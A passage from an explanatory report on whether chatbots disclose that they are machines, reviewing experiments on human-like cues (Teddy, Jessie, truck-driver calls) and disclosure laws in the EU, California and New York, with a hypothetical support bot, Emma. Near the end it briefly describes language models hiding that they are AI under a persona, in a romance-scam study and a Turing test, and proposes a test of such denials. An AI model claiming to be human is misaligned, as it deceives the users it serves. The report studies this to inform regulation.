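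Fillers alone raised interest by 19.7 points, significantly more than fillers and interjections together. The platform later adopted the human-like speech, and Xu and colleagues compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the change. The response rate was 6.8 points higher afterwards, and interest was 12.4 points higher. The comparison had no control group, so a busier season could explain part of the rise, but the gains are about the size expected from the experiment.

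### A chatbot called Teddy

Unlike the truck experiment, another field experiment did not vary the disclosure and the cues separately. For *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) built a Facebook Messenger chatbot for an American shop that buys used women's clothes. Customers described their clothes, received an offer and, if they accepted it, gave their name, address and phone number to get a shipping label.

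The program randomly added up to three cues. The first was a joke just before the offer; other customers had a five-second pause instead. The second was a delay based on message length, at a typing speed of 70 words a minute, so a ten-word message took about 8.6 seconds. Other customers got instant replies. The third, which the researchers call social presence, combined a human name, casual language, typing dots and read receipts.

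Customers without the third cue read the greeting "Hello I am an automated service bot", while those with it read something like "Hi I'm Teddy here to help you". The cue replaced a disclosure with a human name, so a customer who responded better to Teddy may have liked the friendly tone or may not have known that Teddy was a program.

Only 27 of the 323 customers completed a sale. The share was 2.6% with no cues and about 13.4% with all three, a difference Schanke and colleagues report as significant (p < 0.05). But those percentages imply one sale among about 43 customers with no cues and six among about 44 with all three. An exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

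The researchers then ran a larger test, with 546 customers, that varied only one human-like cue, social presence. The share of completed sales was about five percentage points higher with the cue (p = 0.046). This is better evidence that the cue works, but it has the same flaw, because only the control group was told it was dealing with a bot. If customers reacted to the disclosure anything like the way they did in the sales calls, the lack of disclosure alone could explain the difference.

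Schanke and colleagues tested whether the cues worked only when the chatbot hid that it was a machine. They had 52 paid participants chat with the fully human-like chatbot, either under a human name or under the title "Customer Service Chatbot". Participants liked the openly labelled version better, but the difference was significant only at the looser threshold of p < 0.10. The researchers conclude that the extra sales did not depend on hiding the machine, and suggest that people soon recognised the program anyway and felt misled by the name. But the test measured how much people enjoyed the chat, not whether they sold their clothes, and it had only about 26 people per version.

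The typing delay, the cue closest to the laboratory experiments on response time, had no measurable effect on sales. In an analysis of each cue's separate effect, the delay changed the share of completed sales by −1.2 points, with a standard error of 3, while the joke raised it by 6.7 points. The researchers also asked 426 paid participants to rate versions of the chatbot with a single cue. Participants rated the delayed version significantly less likeable than the plain one, which disclosed that it was a bot. Schanke and colleagues point out that a slow chatbot also lowers the hourly wage of people paid per task.

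### Bargaining with a human-like chatbot

The program also varied the offer at random around the shop's usual $3.50 per item. Without human-like cues, a higher offer made no clear difference to whether customers accepted, but with all three cues, each extra dollar raised the share of completed sales by about 15 percentage points.

By these estimates, the cues help more when the offer is higher. At an offer x dollars above the usual one, the three cues raise the share of completed sales by 10.9 + 21.1x percentage points. The gain is about 21 points when the offer is 50 cents above the usual one and disappears when it is 52 cents below. These estimates are rough because they come from very few sales.

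Schanke and colleagues suggest that a human-like chatbot makes customers think about fairness or start to bargain, as they might with a person. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. People rejected low offers from a human more often than low offers from a computer, although at least one experiment found the opposite.

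The delay alone also made customers more sensitive to the offer, by about 16 points per dollar. The researchers don't explain this. Waiting for an answer may give customers more time to think about the price, in which case the effect isn't caused by the chatbot seeming human.

### "Jessie" and "Jessie (bot)"

None of these field experiments shows what customers believed. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked participants, and found that whether they thought they were talking to a machine had little to do with the label they saw. The chatbot asked 790 people on Mechanical Turk to give some of their $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. The name in front of each message was either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", so everyone saw one of these labels at least ten times. About 45% donated.

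After the chat, 34.3% of the people who had talked to "Jessie" thought their partner was human, compared with 36.1% of those who had talked to "Jessie (bot)". The label had no visible effect on belief and did not change donations.

The odds of donating were about 1.55 times as high among people who thought Jessie, the chatbot, was human, which corresponds to roughly 52% of them donating, against 41% of the others. The difference was greater when the chatbot asked personal questions, such as whether people had children. Shi and colleagues conclude that the identity people perceive matters, rather than the one displayed.

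But the researchers randomly assigned the label, not whether participants believed they were talking to a bot. The program identified the purpose of users' messages correctly about 84% of the time, and one participant recognised it as a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". A conversation like that would have given someone good reason both to suspect a bot and to keep the money, while a smooth one would have had the opposite effect on both. Belief and donations could therefore be linked even if belief had no influence on donations.

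A randomly assigned label can in principle reveal the effect of belief, provided that the label affects donations only by changing what people believe:

effect of believing in a human = difference in donation rate between the labels ÷ difference in belief between the labels

If a human label raised the share of people who believed their chat partner was human by 50 percentage points and the donation rate by five, that belief would raise a person's chance of donating by 5 ÷ 0.50, or ten points. In this experiment, the label changed the share of believers by 34.3 − 36.1, or −1.8 points. Dividing by this number gives no usable estimate, because it is close to zero and has the wrong sign.

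Shi and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with only the participants who believed the label they saw. In this group, the odds of donating were about 40% lower among those who saw "Jessie (bot)". But the group includes only about a third of the people who saw "Jessie" and nearly two thirds of those who saw "Jessie (bot)". The label appears to matter only because selecting participants this way made it match what they believed. The analysis therefore compares people who thought they were talking to a human with people who thought they were talking to a bot, and the smoothness of their conversations could again explain the difference in donations.

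People who saw only the name "Jessie" and concluded that it was a bot were the least likely to donate. Shi and colleagues think that a bot posing as a human makes people uncomfortable, and Schanke and colleagues similarly suspect that customers resented the name Teddy. Both explanations are plausible, and a charity that leaves its chatbot unlabelled has reason to consider them, because about two thirds of the people who saw only "Jessie" recognised that it was a bot.

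Participants entered their final donation privately after the chat, and some gave a different amount from the one they had promised. Among those who believed their label, people who thought Jessie was human had about twice the odds of changing the amount. The researchers suggest that people want to look generous in front of another person. Counting promises instead of final donations would therefore have overstated the benefit of seeming human.

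### Whether the cost has shrunk

Most of these results predate today's language models. The truck-driver study appeared in 2026, but an earlier version, *Chatbots in Logistics* (2022), came out three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so its drivers had had little time to get used to such programs. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure put customers off less if they had more experience of AI, so its effect should have weakened as hundreds of millions of people began to use chatbots.

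Disclosing the use of AI can even help in some settings. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a positive effect of disclosing that ChatGPT helped write an advertisement, based on a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment. However, people reading an ad do not have to talk to the program or rely on it to understand them.

In the 2026 experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, a language model created more closeness than real people did, but only when it was labelled as human. Although the experiments measured feelings and not purchases, they suggest that better conversation alone does not remove the negative effect of disclosure. The 80% drop in sales in the 2019 study and the absence of any drop in drivers' interest in the 2022 study do not show that this effect is shrinking, because the studies differ in country, product and measure of success. Finding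 out how much of the 80% drop remains would require repeating the sales calls with a current language model and with customers who use one every week.

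## Laws that require chatbots to say what they are

Some companies must now tell users they are talking to a machine, even if doing so reduces sales. New York's rules for companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026, and a broader European Union rule in August 2026. California's governor signed two more chatbot laws in September 2026, but neither will apply before 2027.

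### The European Union's rule

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name, so a shop with its own support bot can be one. The rule has applied to both old and new chatbots since 2 August 2026.

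The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

According to the Commission, the notice must come no later than the start of the first interaction and must be easy to notice and understand. It can be a greeting, a label or a spoken sentence, but it is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or state only that the system "uses LLMs".

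One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in higher-risk cases, such as those involving children, AI companions, health advice or complaints. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when users ask, or when the conversation suggests they are confused. For example, if a customer asks a support bot when its shift ends, the bot should say it is an AI.

In the experiment by van der Goot and colleagues, Sara's greeting included the words "a chatbot", which seems to meet these requirements. But most people who saw this notice did not remember it, and the Commission does not accept notices that people can easily overlook under normal conditions. Sara also handled complaints, for which the Commission thinks a single notice may not be enough. A regulator could reasonably ask for a more noticeable notice, or for more than one.

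Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the limit.

### When the machine's nature is obvious

Providers don't have to give notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are talking to a machine. This standard comes from the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people it was not designed for, and then asks what an average member of that group would realise.

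The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt that the user is dealing with a machine. Its examples include coding assistants available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in some single-player games. Helpdesk chatbots whose answers users may take for a person's do not qualify. The Commission also notes that people can know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one.

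The results for Sara support this caution. Most people recognised her as a machine even without a disclosure, but a provider that relied on this would have misled roughly one customer in four.

A human profile picture, a natural-sounding voice or a human way of writing makes it less obvious that a chatbot is a machine, so a provider that uses such cues will find it harder to rely on the exception to the notice requirement. Article 50(1) does not prohibit the cues themselves.

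### California and New York

California's first bot law took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

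These conditions exclude many undisclosed chatbots from this law. Teddy, the chatbot that Schanke and colleagues built for a used-clothes shop, had a human name and did not disclose that it was a chatbot, but its offers to customers were genuine. Without an attempt to deceive customers about the offers, hiding that Teddy was a machine would probably not have broken this law.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have tightened the state's bot disclosure law. According to BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025), the bill would have required bots to disclose what they were at first contact and to answer questions about their identity truthfully. It stalled in committee in August 2025 and is now dead.

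Lawmakers had more success with companion chatbots, which can meet users' social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

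The New York Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would otherwise be misled. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours during it. Someone who chats for 20 minutes every evening gets one notice a day, and someone who chats for seven hours without a break gets three.

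According to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, users can't sue under the New York law, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. A year of violations could cost an operator about $5.5 million.

### The laws that start in 2027

California's new law on customer service chatbots, AB 1609, comes closest to the situations in the experiments. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), which reproduces the text. These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as a human, and they must clearly disclose that it is a machine if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) leaves out the "reasonable person" condition and describes a duty to disclose whenever a customer is talking to a chatbot.

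The companies must also let customers ask for a human agent during business hours, then try to provide one within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text does not specify whether every misleading chat counts as a separate violation. If each one does, a thousand such chats could cost a company almost $10 million.

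The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* lists the Communications Workers of America, a union, as the bill's sponsor and the California Bankers Association among its opponents. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the bill sets no other date.

The other new law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, protects children who use companion chatbots. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that the law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must instead tell them they are dealing with AI and repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions", with no fixed interval.

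The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. For the next six months, California would have no specific reminder rule for minors. After that, a reminder every three hours would rarely matter, because the default settings will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them.

Operators will also have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, or from simulating romantic interest. This is the most direct limit on human-like behavior among the rules here, though it does not cover a chatbot's name or how fast it replies.

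| Rule | Applies to | When a notice is required | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Bots used online to sell or to influence votes | No general duty, but a notice protects against liability for deception | Not specified |
| New York, since November 2025 | AI companions | Always | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours |
| California SB 243, since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors |
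| EU Article 50(1), since August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Unless the machine's nature is obvious | By the first interaction; under the guidelines, also when users ask and, in riskier settings, at intervals |
| California AB 1609, from January 2027 | Customer service chatbots of large companies | If a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Not specified |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Companion chatbots open to children | Always for children | Periodically |

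### A support bot called Emma

Suppose that an online shop's support bot introduces itself as Emma, shows typing dots and waits four seconds before each reply.

In the EU, a shop's chatbot called Emma needs a notice saying that it is an AI system. "Hi, I'm Emma, your assistant" is too vague, but "Hi, I'm Emma, an AI system" should be enough for a question about delivery times, especially if a label next to the name stays visible. The shop can keep the name, the typing dots and the delayed replies. Article 50(1) of the AI Act would not apply if employees were the customer's main contacts and properly reviewed and sent each reply themselves, because the Commission exempts AI tools that only help staff write.

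Emma, a shop's support bot, probably won't need a notice in California or New York in December 2026. California's SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, and Emma would hardly count as a companion under New York's rules. California's 2019 law applies only if the shop uses Emma to deceive customers in order to make a sale.

AB 1609 will change this in January if the shop is large enough. Emma would clearly break the law by saying "I'm a real person." It is less clear whether a first name and typing dots already represent Emma as human, and no court has had the chance to decide. These cues make a reasonable person more likely to be misled, so the shop would be wise to add a notice that Emma is a chatbot.

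The shop could also try to avoid the notice by making Emma less human-like. A chatbot as plain as the one in Bührke and colleagues' bike-rental experiment would probably not need a notice, so AB 1609 gives companies a mild reason to drop human-like cues. The EU rule gives helpdesks less reason to do so, since they will usually need the notice anyway.

It is also unclear how many people a chatbot must fool before a "reasonable person" is likely to be misled. Sara would not need a notice if the threshold is most people, but would need one if it is one in four. AB 1609's wording, "is likely to be misled", seems slightly easier to meet than SB 243's "would be misled".

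A notice that Emma is a chatbot would not explain the four-second wait, and customers may still think Emma is spending that time on their order. EU consumer law separately prohibits companies from misleading people about the main characteristics of a product or service, but a short pause in a support chat would rarely count as one.

### Repeated reminders

The case for repeating a notice is that people miss or forget a single one, as many users did with Sara's. Someone using a companion chatbot may also see the first notice months before the relationship becomes important to them.

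Repeating a notice doesn't guarantee that people take it in. In the charity experiment by Shi and colleagues, a label in front of every message had no visible effect on what people believed. The Commission also warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often.

A reminder linked to what the user has just said may work better. Manoj and colleagues' chatbot, which added disclaimers to its emotional replies, is some evidence for this, although it also changed the timing of those replies.

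Another objection is that reminders can distress people. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot may already know that it is a program and value it partly because a program won't gossip or judge. The reminder doesn't correct a mistake for this person and may only stress that no human is listening. A three-hour timer could deliver it during a conversation about grief or suicide. Users who chat for three hours without a break may also be among the most isolated.

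This objection is serious for reminders on a fixed timer, but less so for reminders in general. The Commission recommends notices that take account of the context, which leaves a provider room to choose a better moment and kinder words. New York also requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, so a reminder can come with a way to reach a human. Some users do believe they are talking to a person, and they may be hurt more if they discover the truth after months of attachment.

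A reminder can also be useful to people who already know they are talking to a machine. SB 243 combines it with a suggestion to take a break, which may help a teenager who has never doubted that the companion is a program. If the break suggestion is the main benefit, the operator could make it without repeating that the chatbot isn't human.

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Manoj and colleagues tested whether reminders upset people who are attached to a chatbot. An experiment could randomly assign regular companion users to receive reminders every three hours, reminders delayed until a calm moment, only suggestions to take a break, or a single notice at the start. It would need to measure mood and loneliness over several weeks, as well as beliefs about the chatbot, because reminders could correct a few users' beliefs while making many others feel worse.

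### Asking the chatbot directly

Disclosure on request informs people when they have doubts, but it works only if the chatbot answers truthfully. Current language models can follow instructions to hide what they are, as one did in the romance-scam study. GPT-4.5, when given a persona, could hardly have won most of its Turing test games if it had admitted to being a program whenever judges asked.

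Those experiments show what a model can do when someone wants it to pass as human, but they don't show how often an ordinary support bot would deny being a machine. That may depend as much on the operator's instructions as on the model. An instruction such as "You are Emma, a friendly member of our team" could lead a chatbot to claim to be a person even if the operator never intended it to.

The shop can test this by asking Emma in many different ways whether she is human, including late in long conversations and in every language she supports. If she never claims to be human in 300 independent tries, the true rate of false answers is probably below 1%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 ÷ 300. But if 100,000 customers a year ask, a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 false answers. A permanent label beside the chat would at least show those customers that the answer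 was wrong.
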